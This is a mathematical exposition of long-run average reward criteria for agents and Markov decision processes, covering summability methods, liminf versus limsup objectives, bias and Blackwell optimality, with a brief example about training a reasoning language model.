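The other stretches of 0s don't change this, because they are too far away. When γ^(k!) is 1/2, the previous stretch ends so early that it has almost no weight, and the next one doesn't start until step (k+1)!. The remaining weight halves every k! steps, so only 2^(−(k+1)) of the total is left by then. The lower Abel limit is therefore 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. A block in the doubling-block stream can't have more than about a quarter of the weight either, but nearby blocks with the same reward are close enough to contribute nearly another quarter. Their combined weight therefore stays near 1/2.

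### Repeated averages and leading digits

Further rounds of averaging don't produce a limit for a bounded stream either, but they can make the swing smaller. For the doubling-block stream, averaging the Cesàro means reduces the range from 1/3–2/3 to about 0.471–0.529, and a third round of averaging reduces it to about 0.494–0.506.

In 1965, Betty Flehinger used repeated averaging to study the leading digits of whole numbers (Janvresse and de la Rue, 2011, *Averaging along Uniform Random Integers*). The share of the numbers from 1 to n whose first digit is 1 never settles as n grows. Flehinger averaged these shares repeatedly and took the lower and upper limits after each round. As the number of rounds grows, both limits approach log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, the frequency Benford's law gives for a first digit of 1 in many real data sets. Janvresse and de la Rue report that after k rounds both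 limits are within (9/10)^k of log₁₀ 2.

The doubling-block stream is the same problem in base 4, since the numbers from 4^k to 2·4^k − 1 are exactly those whose base-4 form starts with 1. The corresponding value is log₄ 2 = 1/2.

### The logarithmic mean

A single average can also do the job if its weights spread out more slowly. The logarithmic mean gives step k a weight proportional to 1/k:

Lₙ = (r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/3 + ... + rₙ/n)/ln n.

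The divisor is ln n because the weights 1, 1/2, ..., 1/n add up to roughly ln n. Steps 1,000 to 1,999 together have about the same weight as steps 1,000,000 to 1,999,999, which is ln 2 before the division. A block's weight depends on the factor by which the step number grows across it, and this suits a stream whose blocks each double the step number.

In the doubling-block stream, each block of 1s adds about ln 2 to the sum, and each full cycle adds ln 4 to ln n. An unfinished cycle changes the sum by a bounded amount, which tends to 0 when divided by ln n. So Lₙ tends to ln 2/ln 4 = 1/2. *Solutions to several problems on infinite sumset configurations* (2026) uses the same block-by-block count for a set of whole numbers whose logarithmic mean is 3/10, although the share of numbers up to n in the set never settles.

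The logarithmic mean never contradicts the long-run average. Bingham and Gashi (2014), in *Logarithmic moving averages*, note that whenever the Cesàro means converge, the logarithmic means do too. The reason is much the same as for Abel means: summation by parts gives

r₁ + r₂/2 + ... + rₙ/n = C₁/2 + C₂/3 + ... + Cₙ₋₁/n + Cₙ,

so Lₙ is, up to a vanishing error, a weighted average of Cesàro means, and almost all of the weight eventually moves to late ones.

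But Lₙ converges very slowly. At the end of the tenth block of 1s, after 524,287 steps, it is 0.556, and the 0s that follow bring it down to 0.528. At the ends of later blocks of 1s, it exceeds 1/2 by about 0.74/ln n, so this excess takes about 10³² steps to fall to 0.01. This may be acceptable for a definition of long-run reward, but nobody could estimate the value by watching an agent.

Janvresse and de la Rue give another way to think about the slowness. Suppose an inspector checks step n with probability 1/n, independently of all other steps. Then the latest inspection up to step n is equally likely to have been at any step from 1 to n. For a stream of 0s and 1s, they prove that the average over the inspected steps and the logarithmic mean get arbitrarily close, with probability 1. It isn't surprising that we learn so little from a million steps, since they include only about 14 inspections.

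The logarithmic mean also fails to converge if the blocks grow faster. Let the reward be 1 at steps 2^(4^k) to 2^(2·4^k) − 1 and 0 otherwise, so the 1s fall at steps 2 and 3, steps 16 to 255, steps 65,536 to 4,294,967,295 and so on. Now ln n, instead of n, doubles during each block. Block k adds about 4^k ln 2 to the sum, so the count from the start of this section applies with ln n in place of n. The logarithmic means keep swinging between values near 1/3 and 2/3.

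We could instead use weights proportional to 1/(k ln k), which add up to roughly ln ln n and give the new stream the value 1/2. But the average under these weights never settles for a stream in which ln ln n doubles during each block. The same problem recurs, with a different stream, for each further choice of weights of this kind.

### Steinhaus's theorem

Could a cleverer choice of weights handle every bounded stream? Hugo Steinhaus proved in 1911 that none can. The theorem covers any method that we can write as an infinite table of weights. Row n contains weights aₙ₁, aₙ₂, aₙ₃, ..., and the method replaces the stream by the row averages

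aₙ₁r₁ + aₙ₂r₂ + aₙ₃r₃ + ....

If these approach a limit as n grows, the limit is the value of the stream. For Cesàro averaging, row n has the weight 1/n in its first n places and 0 after that. A table is regular if it gives every convergent stream its ordinary limit. Agnew (1944), in *Summability of subsequences*, works from three conditions that make a table regular:

- The weight on any one step tends to 0 as we go down the rows.
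- The sum of the weights in row n tends to 1.
- The sum of the absolute values of the weights in a row never exceeds some fixed bound.

By Steinhaus's theorem, every regular table has a stream of 0s and 1s whose row averages don't converge. We can build one in stages. Once the rewards up to step K are fixed, the first condition guarantees that some row far down the table has almost no weight on those K steps. The weights in that row have a finite total size, so there is a later step K′ after which they add up to almost nothing. The steps from K + 1 to K′ must then have a total weight close to 1. We set all of their rewards to 1, which makes the row's average close to 1 whatever rewards come after step K′.

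We then do the same from K′ onwards with 0s, using a lower row and a smaller error, and keep alternating. The row averages come near both 1 and 0 infinitely often, so they have no limit. For Cesàro averaging, this produces streams much like the one with factorial stretches. Agnew uses the same steps to prove a more general result about subsequences, and obtains Steinhaus's theorem from the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ....

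The theorem also covers Abel averaging, although γ varies continuously. The values γ = 1 − 1/n give a regular table with one row for each n, and a stream whose averages under this table don't converge can't have an Abel limit.

A table that gives a value to every stream of 0s and 1s also gives one to every bounded stream, by a theorem of Hans Hahn cited in *Summability of Subsequences of a Divergent Sequence by Regular Matrices II* (Boos, 2019). *Tauberian theorems for ordinary convergence* (Leonetti, 2020) proves that for every regular table, some stream of 0s and 1s has row averages that don't converge, even if we discard infinitely many rows, as long as their share of the first n rows tends to 0. A rule that gives a value to every bounded stream, such as a Banach limit, therefore can't be expressed as a regular table.

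### How common are these streams?

The two standard ways to measure how common such streams are give opposite answers. Every stream of 0s and 1s can be made by deleting terms from 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Suppose we flip a fair coin for each term to determine whether to keep it. According to a theorem of Buck and Pollard that Boos cites, a bounded sequence has a long-run average exactly when almost all subsequences chosen this way have one. Since 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has the average 1/2, a stream made this way has a long-run average with probability 1.

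The other approach is to look at what can still happen after any finite beginning. Imagine two players who build a stream together, taking turns to add a finite stretch of any length. Either player can keep the averages swinging by adding runs of 1s and 0s long enough to outweigh everything before them. Mathematicians call a set of streams meager if a player can always keep the finished stream out of it by choosing what to add. According to Leonetti, Keogh and Petersen proved in 1958 that for any divergent sequence and any regular table, the subsequences to which the table gives a value form a meager set.

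Whether the averages settle depends on where an agent's rewards come from. If the rewards are independent coin tosses, the averages will almost certainly settle. But an agent that can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at every step, as in the one-state model of Bishop and colleagues, can make the averages swing forever by alternating longer and longer stretches of 0s and 1s.

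## Should an agent maximise the lower or the upper average?

An agent that compares policies by their long-run averages cannot score a policy whose averages do not converge. The usual fix is to score every policy by its lower average or by its upper average. For the doubling-block stream, these are 1/3 and 2/3.

If the lower average is a, then for any small ε > 0 there is a step after which every Cesàro mean is at least a − ε. If the upper average is b, the Cesàro means are only guaranteed to exceed b − ε infinitely often, perhaps very rarely. Venel and Ziliotto (2020), in *History-dependent evaluations in POMDPs*, describe an agent that maximises the lower average as "pessimistic about the length of the game", and one that maximises the upper average as optimistic about it.

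The gap between the lower and upper averages can be fairly small. Haddad, in *Probabilistic Aspects of Computer Science*, gives a history made of two-step cycles that earn either 4 or 9 in total. In round i = 0, 1, 2, ..., the poorer cycle runs 2^i times and then the richer one runs 2^i times. The upper average is 13/4 per step, reached at the end of every round. The lower average is 17/6, which the running average approaches at the end of each round's poorer half.

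### Costs and opponents

The two averages swap roles when an agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. The lower average of −r₁, −r₂, −r₃, ... is minus the upper average of r₁, r₂, r₃, ..., so a cautious agent should minimise the upper average of its costs.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither average is cautious for both. *Mean-payoff and Energy Discrete Bidding Games* (2025) defines the payoff as the lower average, and the maximiser wins if it is at least 0. Subtracting 1/2 from every reward in the doubling-block stream gives a lower average of −1/6 and an upper average of 1/6. The minimiser therefore wins under this rule, but would lose if the payoff were the upper average.

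*The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026) treats games with any number of players and gives each player the lower average of their own rewards. This is cautious for every player, but the payoffs of two players need not sum to zero even when their rewards do at every step. For example, if one player receives the shifted doubling-block stream and another receives its negative, both have a payoff of −1/6.

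For many games the choice doesn't affect the value, meaning the amount that one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to. *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (2026) notes this for games in which two players move a token around a finite graph and collect the weights on its edges. Both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the token's position. If the value is v, the maximiser's strategy allows only cycles with an average weight of at least v. Every long path consists of such cycles plus a leftover of bounded length, so the lower average is at least v. Similarly, the minimiser's strategy keeps the upper average at or below v.

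Chance moves and simultaneous choices don't change this when both players see everything. Gimbert, Renault and colleagues point out in *On Values of Repeated Games with Signals* (2016) that Mertens and Neyman's proof for finite stochastic games also yields a value under the upper average, equal to the uniform value. When the players have private information, there may be no value. In one example from the paper, neither player sees the state or the other's actions. The maximiser can't guarantee more than −1/2, and the minimiser can't hold the maximiser below 1/2. The averages converge in every play of that game, so it would have no value under the lower average either.

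### Adding streams

Neither the lower nor the upper average is linear. Swapping the 0s and 1s in the doubling-block stream gives a complementary stream with Cesàro means 1 − Cₙ, so its lower and upper averages are again 1/3 and 2/3. The two streams add up to 1, 1, 1, ..., whose lower and upper averages are both 1. But their lower averages add up to only 2/3, and their upper averages to 4/3.

If two reward streams have lower averages a and b, then for any ε > 0 their late means are at least a − ε and b − ε, so the late means of their sum are at least a + b − 2ε. The lower average of the sum is therefore at least the sum of the lower averages. Similarly, the upper average of the sum is at most the sum of the upper averages. If at least one of the streams has a long-run average, both inequalities become equalities.

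With either average, adding the same stream to two options can reverse their order. By lower averages, a constant 0.4 ranks above the doubling-block stream, which scores 1/3. Adding the complement to both raises the constant option to 0.4 + 1/3, or about 0.73, but turns the doubling-block stream into a constant 1. By upper averages, the doubling-block stream scores 2/3 and ranks above a constant 0.6, but adding the complement to both puts it below, with 1 against about 1.27. An agent that owns two income streams therefore can't evaluate them separately and add the results.

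### Taking the expectation first or last

When rewards are random, we must also choose whether to take the expectation before or after the lower or upper average. For example, an agent might receive the doubling-block stream if a single fair coin toss lands heads, and its complement if it lands tails. The expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so the average of the expected rewards is 1/2. But the realised average swings between 1/3 and 2/3 in every run, so the expected lower average is 1/3 and the expected upper average is 2/3.

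Suppose somebody ends the process at a late step and pays the agent its average reward so far. If they fix the step before the coin toss, the expected payment is 1/2. If they are hostile and choose the step after seeing the coin, they can wait until the average of the resulting stream is low and pay only 1/3. A friendly person with the same information would pay 2/3.

For bounded rewards, the order is always

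expected lower average ≤ lower average of the expected rewards ≤ upper average of the expected rewards ≤ expected upper average.

The first inequality is a case of Fatou's lemma, and the last follows from it by changing signs. To prove the first, let m be the infimum of the Cesàro means from step N onwards in a given run. Since m ≤ Cₙ for every n ≥ N, the expected value of m is at most the expected value of each such Cₙ. As N grows, m rises to the lower average of the run, and its expected value rises to the expected lower average. Fatou's lemma extends the inequality for sums to random mixtures, such as the coin toss, which is half of one stream plus half of the other.

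Writers use the same name for different members of this chain. *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Venel and Ziliotto, 2015) reports that "long-run average payoff" often means the expected lower average. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) uses nearly the same name for the lower average of the expected rewards.

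Taking expectations before averaging makes the mathematics easier. Haddad shows that for any history-dependent policy there is another that depends only on the step number and the current state, and has the same probabilities for the state and action at every step. The two policies therefore have the same expected reward at each step, and the same averages of those expected rewards. Their path averages can differ, as the coin toss shows. Replacing the single toss with a fresh toss at every step keeps each expected reward at 1/2, but the realised averages then converge to 1/2 with probability 1, so the expected lower average rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

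### A good expected average with bad runs

A policy can have high expected averages even though its realised average repeatedly falls close to 0. In an example from Venel and Ziliotto's 2015 paper, the agent can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at every step. It chooses at random at steps 1, 3, 15, 255, 65,535 and so on, and repeats each choice until the next step on the list. If it picks 0 with probability 1% each time, the expected reward is 0.99 at every step. But with probability 1 the agent picks 0 infinitely often, and it repeats each choice for far more steps than came before. If it picks 0 at step 255, for example, its average is below 0.004 by the time it chooses again. The expected lower average is therefore 0.

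It isn't obvious that a cautious agent should care about a lower average of 0. The choices are so sparse that the agent has about a 92% chance of never picking 0 in the first 10⁷⁷ steps. A lower average of 0 means that collapses never stop happening, but it doesn't mean that one is likely within any horizon we might care about.

In a large class of problems, an agent can avoid such collapses with almost no loss in average reward. In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only signals that may carry information about the state. With finitely many states, actions and signals, the best expected average over n steps converges to a limit as n grows. Venel and Ziliotto proved that for any ε > 0, some policy has an expected lower average within ε of that limit. No policy can exceed the limit, because its expected average over n steps can't exceed the best one for that n. The optimal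 value is therefore the same whether we take the liminf before or after the expectation.

### What an optimist gains from hidden rewards

The upper average behaves differently. A POMDP in Venel and Ziliotto's 2020 paper has two states, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. At each step the agent either stays or switches. It starts in each state with probability 1/2 and never receives any information, not even its rewards. Whatever it does, its expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so the limit value is 1/2.

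Now let the agent stay for 2 steps, switch, stay for 16 steps, switch, stay for 512 steps, switch, and so on, with the n-th stay lasting 2^(n²) steps. The realised averages depend on where it started:

| Steps completed | Average if the first reward is 1 | Average if the first reward is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.150 | 0.850 |
| 533 | 0.968 | 0.032 |
| 66,070 | 0.008 | 0.992 |

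In both runs, the average comes arbitrarily close to 1 and to 0 infinitely often, so the expected upper average is 1, twice the limit value, and the expected lower average is 0. If the agent had stayed put forever, the upper and lower averages would both have been 1/2. An agent that maximises the upper average therefore prefers a policy whose average swings widely, even though that policy's expected average is no higher at any horizon.

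The extra value disappears if the agent can observe its rewards. Venel and Ziliotto prove that the best expected upper average then equals the limit value again. In the example, the agent would move to the good state and stay there, so both would be 1. They derive this from a result about beliefs, in which each reward is replaced by its expected value given what the agent has observed so far, and the upper average of these expected values is taken in each run. The best expected value of that upper average always equals the limit value.

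A related theorem in the same paper, about weighted averages whose weights may depend on the past, helps to explain why. If the weights change little from step to step and depend only on what the agent has already observed, the best expected weighted average is close to the limit value. It can be much higher if the weights depend on the future. For example, if every reward is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, averaging over only the first thousand consecutive 1s gives 1, though the long-run average is 1/2. The upper average also uses information that the agent lacks, because it evaluates each run at the times when that run's average is highest.

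In finite POMDPs where the agent observes its rewards, the upper average gives no higher optimum than the lower. This weakens the most natural argument for the upper average, that an agent might be able to stop when its average is high. To recognise such a moment, the agent would have to know something about its rewards.

### When the optimal values coincide

The two criteria also have the same optimal value in every finite MDP whose state the agent can see, but they can disagree about which policies are optimal. For example, an agent that can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at every step could produce the stream with factorial stretches. This is optimal under the upper average, which is 1, but not under the lower average, which is 0.

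If the best lower and upper averages are both v, then any policy that maximises the lower average also maximises the upper average, because its upper average is at least v and can't be more. A policy that maximises the upper average may not maximise the lower one. This seems to me the strongest reason for using the lower average as the objective.

The upper average is still useful for proving limits on what policies can achieve, because "no policy has an upper average above v" is stronger than the same statement about lower averages. Proofs that the optimal lower and upper averages are equal often combine this bound with a policy whose lower average is v. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) does this for robust MDPs, where the agent knows only that the transition probabilities belong to some set and wants the best worst-case average. The result requires a policy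 that can learn to achieve the optimal average for any transition probabilities in that set.

*Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (Wang and Si, 2025) studies problems in which an opponent may change the transition probabilities at every step. In these problems, the best worst-case lower and upper averages are equal whenever a certain equation for the optimal average has a solution. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) relies on a similar result, that the values are equal under all four payoff conventions considered.

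Recent work on partially observed problems usually starts from the liminf. Asadi and colleagues list several quantities with the same optimal value as their objective, including the expected lower average and the limit of the best discounted values. They don't list the expected upper average, and the blind agent example shows that its optimal value can differ from the others in a POMDP.

Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, define the long-run average as the liminf in each run, and state that their equivalence proof and complexity results carry over to the limsup. They translate robust POMDPs into partially observed games and back, preserving the probability distribution of the long-run average up to a constant factor. The same translation works for either average, but the two values of a given problem can still differ. For the blind agent, the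 liminf value is 1/2 and the limsup value is 1.

Latha and colleagues also allow objectives that penalise variation between runs, such as the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Maximising the lower average instead guards against fluctuation within a run. In the coin toss between the doubling-block stream and its complement, the lower average is 1/3 in both runs, so its variance is 0. If the coin instead decides between 1 forever and 0 forever, the lower average has variance 1/4, though the average is constant within each run.

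### Caution at finite horizons

A cautious agent has good reason to prefer the lower average to the upper, but even an optimal lower average doesn't guarantee any level of reward by a given step. Suppose again that the agent can choose 0 or 1 at every step, and that it chooses 0 at prime-numbered steps and 1 at all others. The fraction of steps that are prime tends to 0, so its lower and upper averages are both 1, the best possible. But after a million steps it has given up 78,498 units of reward and its average is about 0.92, and its total loss continues to grow without bound.

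A general result in Wang and Si's 2026 paper shows that a policy can be optimal for both averages while its shortfall grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. The shortfall is the gap between the policy's total expected reward and what the optimal average would have earned over the same time. For learning algorithms that keep exploring, it typically grows like the square root of the number of steps.

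Wang and Si also construct a policy that avoids this growth. It follows the best stationary policy for the worst-case model while testing statistically whether the observed transitions fit that model. If the test rejects the model, the policy switches to a learning algorithm for the rest of the current period. Successive periods get longer, and false alarms get rarer. The policy is still optimal in the long run, and its shortfall stays bounded.

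An agent that needs protection from a particular date should fix a step N and compare streams by their lowest Cesàro mean from N onwards. The lower average is the limit of this quantity as N grows, but it can rank streams differently than a fixed N does. A stream of a million 0s followed by 1s forever has a lower average of 1, against 1/3 for the doubling-block stream. But the doubling-block stream's mean is never below 1/3, while the other stream's mean doesn't reach 1/3 until step 1,500,000.

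## What do the averages give in a finite Markov decision process?

In an MDP with finitely many states, the long-run average of the expected rewards exists under every stationary policy. Under such a policy, the states form a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. If P is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j in one step, the entries of Pⁿ are the corresponding probabilities for n steps. If the column vector r lists the expected reward in each state, the expected rewards at steps 1, 2, 3, ... are r, Pr, P²r, ..., with one entry for each starting state. Whether their averages converge therefore depends on the powers of P.

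### The matrix P*

The one-trip robot alternates between two states, charged and flat, so its matrix P has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Two steps bring the robot back to where it started. P² is therefore the identity matrix I, P³ is P again, and the powers never converge. But in the average

(I + P + P² + ... + Pⁿ⁻¹)/n

I and P have nearly equal weight in the average, so its entries all tend to 1/2 as n grows. Multiplying this limit by the rewards, 1 when charged and 0 when flat, gives an average reward of 1/2 from either starting state.

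These averages converge for every transition matrix, and P* is the usual name for the limit. The Hardy–Littlewood theorem gives a short proof. Each entry of Pⁿ is a probability, so as n varies it forms a bounded stream, and we only need to show that the Abel means of that stream converge. They are the entries of

(1−γ)(I + γP + γ²P² + ...) = (1−γ)(I − γP)⁻¹.

By Cramer's rule, each entry is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. As γ approaches 1, such a ratio either converges or grows without bound, so it can't oscillate forever. These entries stay between 0 and 1, so they converge. *Chapter 6. Long Run Average Cost Problem*, a set of lecture notes, uses the same argument to show that every stationary policy has an average cost. It also follows that no stationary policy in a finite MDP can have the doubling-block stream as its expected rewards, because the Abel means of that stream oscillate forever.

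Another set of notes, *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs*, points out that when the powers of P converge, P* is their limit. Averaging is needed only for chains that keep cycling.

Row i of P* lists the expected long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state if it starts in state i. The rows can differ if the chain contains several groups of states that the agent can't leave once it enters them. *The Functional Equations of Undiscounted Markov Renewal Programming* (Schweitzer and Federgruen, 1978) gives each entry as a sum over these groups. Each term is the probability that the agent ends up in the group, multiplied by the share of time it then spends in the given state.

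*Chapter 6. Long Run Average Cost Problem* gives an example with four states, using costs instead of rewards. From state 0, the agent moves to state 1 or state 3 with probability 1/2 each. State 1 has no cost, and the agent stays there forever. From state 3, the agent alternates between states 3 and 2, which have costs of 1 and 2 respectively. The average cost is 0 from state 1, 3/2 from states 2 and 3, and 3/4 from state 0, though no single run from state 0 averages 3/4.

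### Policies that depend on the past

History-dependent policies can prevent convergence even when there is only one state. In the one-state model of Bishop and colleagues, the agent can earn 1 or 0 at each step. A stationary policy must pick the 1 with the same probability u every time, so its average is u. But a policy that depends on the step number can vary this probability to produce any stream of expected rewards between 0 and 1. If the expected rewards are all 0 or 1, the policy is deterministic. For example, picking the 1 exactly when the step number starts with 1 in base 4 produces the doubling-block stream. Bishop and colleagues turn each of their example streams into a policy in this way, so all four patterns of lower and upper limits can occur.

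*Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs* has a similar example with two states, which earn 2 and −2 per step. The agent spends 1 step in the first state, 3 in the second, 9 in the first, 27 in the second and so on. Its average reward is exactly −1 after each stay in the second state, and approaches 1 over successive stays in the first (14/13 after 13 steps, 122/121 after 121). A deterministic stationary policy that starts in the first state has only three possible averages: 2 if it stays, −2 if it moves and then stays, and 0 if it alternates.

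Both policies need to count steps without limit, which an agent with finite memory can't do. If we treat each pair of a state and a memory content as a new state, we get a larger finite MDP in which the agent's policy is stationary, so its average exists.

### The best values agree anyway

When the number of states is finite, an agent has nothing to gain from averages that don't converge. Suppose we score every policy by its lower average, lower Abel limit, upper Abel limit and upper average, and find the best value of each score over all policies. According to Bishop and colleagues, Feĭnberg proved in *An ε-optimal control of finite Markov chain with average reward criterion* (1980) that these four best values are equal in every MDP with finitely many states, though they can differ when there are infinitely many. If the number of actions is also finite, a single stationary policy attains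 all four.

With infinitely many actions, stationary policies can do much worse than policies that change over time. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, and 0 forever after. At each step its operator chooses a risk of breaking it from 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. A stationary policy has the same positive risk at every step, so the machine eventually breaks with probability 1, and the average is 0. If the operator instead chooses 1/256 at the first step, 1/512 at the second, 1/1,024 at the third and so on, the risks add up to 1/128. The machine then has a better than 99% chance of never breaking, and the expected average is above 0.99. Starting with smaller risks brings the average as close to 1 as we like, but no policy reaches 1, because even the first step carries some risk.

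The operator in this example needs only a clock. Feĭnberg proved that a clock is enough in general, under mild technical conditions on the action sets. For any ε > 0, some non-randomised policy that depends only on the step number and the current state comes within ε of the best average. *Finite state Markov decision models with average reward criteria* (1994) shows that nearly optimal policies exist even without a clock, as long as the agent has different information about the past at each step.

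The example also shows that a slight change in policy can make the average jump. A constant risk of one in a billion gives an average of 0, but if the operator could choose a risk of exactly 0, the average would be 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor*, mention such jumps as one reason methods that improve a policy by small changes can have trouble with average reward.

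### Bias

The one-trip robot has the same average reward whether it starts charged or flat, though starting charged is better. To measure how much better, we subtract the average from every reward and add up the differences. If the robot starts charged, the differences are 1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2, ..., and their running totals are 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0, .... These totals have no limit, but their long-run average is 1/4. If the robot starts flat, the totals are −1/2, 0, −1/2, 0, ..., with a long-run average of −1/4.

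The numbers 1/4 and −1/4 are the biases of the two states. In general, the bias of a state under a stationary policy is the Cesàro sum of the expected rewards minus the average, starting from that state. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, define it in this way. Abel's method gives the same result. For the charged start,

1/2 − γ/2 + γ²/2 − ... = 1/(2(1+γ)),

which tends to 1/4 as γ approaches 1. Here the two methods do their original job of summing a divergent series. If the powers of P converge, the differences have an ordinary sum, and neither method is needed.

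The two biases differ by 1/2, which is the value of starting with a charged battery. A robot that starts charged is ahead by one delivery after every odd number of steps and level after every even number, so its average lead is 1/2. *Chapter 6. Long Run Average Cost Problem* gives another way to compute this difference for chains in which every state can be reached from every other. We add up the reward minus the average at each step until the agent first reaches the state we are comparing with. The robot goes from the charged state to the flat state in one step, so the difference is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

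We can also find the biases without summing a series, by solving a set of linear equations. Write g for the average and h(s) for the bias of state s. Separating the first reward from the rest gives the average-reward equation,

g + h(s) = r(s) + the expected bias of the next state.

For the charged state, the left side is 1/2 + 1/4 and the right side is 1 − 1/4, so both are 3/4. For the flat state, 1/2 − 1/4 and 0 + 1/4 are both 1/4.

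The equation determines the average but not the biases, because it still holds if we add the same constant to both biases. For instance, 1/2 and 0 also solve it. Schweitzer and Federgruen show that there is one free constant for each group of states that the agent can't leave. The Cesàro sum gives the solution whose long-run average is 0. We can also compute this solution directly as h = Hr, where H = (I − P + P*)⁻¹ − P*. For the robot, H has the rows (1/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 1/4), and multiplying by the rewards 1 and 0 gives 1/4 and −1/4 again.

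If we apply the equation n times in a row, most of the biases cancel and we get

expected total after n steps = ng + h(starting state) − expected h(state after n steps).

The Cesàro mean of a stationary policy therefore differs from its limit by at most a constant divided by n. The constant is the gap between the largest and the smallest bias, or 1/2 for the robot. (This assumes that the average is the same from every state.)

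The equation also explains why history-dependent policies can't do better. Suppose the best average is the same from every state, and there are finitely many actions. Then there are numbers g and h(s) such that

g + h(s) = the largest value, over all actions, of the reward plus the expected h of the next state.

Under any policy, the agent's expected reward in state s is at most g + h(s) minus the expected h of the next state. Summing over n steps bounds the expected total reward by ng plus a constant, so no policy has an upper average above g. Equality holds for a stationary policy that always takes a maximising action, so its lower average is g. Since the Abel limits lie between the lower and upper averages, all four best values equal g. If the best average depends on the starting state, a similar proof uses a second equation for the averages themselves.

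### The discounted value near γ = 1

Let V(γ) be the discounted value r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ..., without the factor 1−γ. We can split every reward into the average g and the difference from it. The averages contribute g(1 + γ + γ² + ...) = g/(1−γ). The differences contribute a sum that tends to their Abel sum, the bias h. So for γ near 1,

V(γ) = g/(1−γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ approaches 1.

For the robot that starts charged, V(γ) = 1/(1−γ²), which is 5.263 at γ = 0.9 and 50.2513 at γ = 0.99. The first two terms of the expansion give 5.25 and 50.25. The remaining terms, (1−γ)/8 + (1−γ)²/16 + ..., shrink about tenfold in total each time 1−γ shrinks tenfold.

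Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace the two-term version to David Blackwell's 1962 paper *Discrete dynamic programming* and the full series to Arthur Veinott's 1969 work. In his abstract, reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell writes that he treats the undiscounted problem as a limiting case of the discounted one, and that this seems simpler than Ronald Howard's earlier method.

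Multiplying the expansion by 1−γ gives the Abel mean, (1−γ)V(γ) = g + (1−γ)h + ..., so the contribution of the bias h disappears as γ tends to 1. Without this factor, the discounted values of two policies with the same average differ by an amount that tends to the difference in their biases.

### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Such a policy must have the best average, because the term g/(1−γ) outweighs the other terms of the expansion as γ approaches 1. It must also have the best bias among the policies with the best average, and later terms break any remaining ties.

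Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the standard proof that, when states and actions are finite, some policy is optimal for all these discount factors at once. For a stationary policy, V(γ) is a ratio of two polynomials. The difference between two such ratios is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. There are finitely many starting states and finitely many stationary policies that don't randomise, so above some discount factor the ranking of these policies from each state no longer changes. One of them is optimal from every state at a discount factor above that point, and it therefore stays optimal as γ approaches 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that, by the same reasoning, we can divide the discount factors from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals, each with a stationary policy that is optimal throughout.

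*Chapter 6. Long Run Average Cost Problem* shows that a Blackwell optimal policy is also at least as good on average as any history-dependent policy. For γ close to 1, the Blackwell optimal policy's Abel mean is at least as high as the other policy's. Its average is therefore at least as high as the other policy's lower Abel limit, which is at least as high as that policy's lower average.

### Policies that waste their early rewards

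An average-optimal policy need not be Blackwell optimal. In the four-state example from *Chapter 6. Long Run Average Cost Problem*, the agent has a second action in state 0 that leads to the same states with the same probabilities but costs 1 more. Both actions give the best possible average cost, 3/4, so an agent that considers only the average has no reason to avoid the second. Blackwell optimality rules out the second action because its extra cost makes the bias worse by 1.

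Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example in which the ranking of three actions depends on the discount factor. The agent chooses among them once, and all rewards after the third step are 0.

| Action | First three rewards | Discounted value | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0, 6, −8 | 6γ − 8γ² | −2 |
| a₃ | 0, 8/3, −16/9 | 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9 | 8/9 |

All three actions have an average reward of 0, so all are average-optimal. Each action's bias is its total reward, which is highest for a₁. But a discounting agent with γ between 1/4 and 1/2 chooses a₂, because it gives too little weight to the loss of 8 at the third step. a₁ is optimal for every γ ≥ 1/2, so it is Blackwell optimal, though it ties with a₃ at γ = 3/4.

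Under a stationary policy, the expected total reward after n steps is n times the average plus a bounded amount, so the expected totals of two stationary policies with the same average from every state never differ by more than a fixed amount. The policy that earns 0 at prime-numbered steps and 1 at all others is also average-optimal, but its total losses grow without bound, which is possible only because it isn't stationary.

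### Beyond the bias

Two policies can have the same average and bias but different discounted values at every discount factor. Suppose one policy earns 1 at the first step, the other earns 1 at the second, and both earn 0 otherwise. Both have an average of 0 and a bias of 1. Their discounted values are 1 and γ, so only the first is Blackwell optimal.

In a practical case, a language model being trained to reason might earn 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else. Every response ends, so the average reward is 0 for all policies, and the bias is the probability of a correct answer. The next term of the expansion penalises the length of correct responses. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Blackwell optimality to pick, among the policies that succeed most often, the one with the shortest correct responses. A smaller discount factor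 might favour a policy that answers quickly but is wrong more often.

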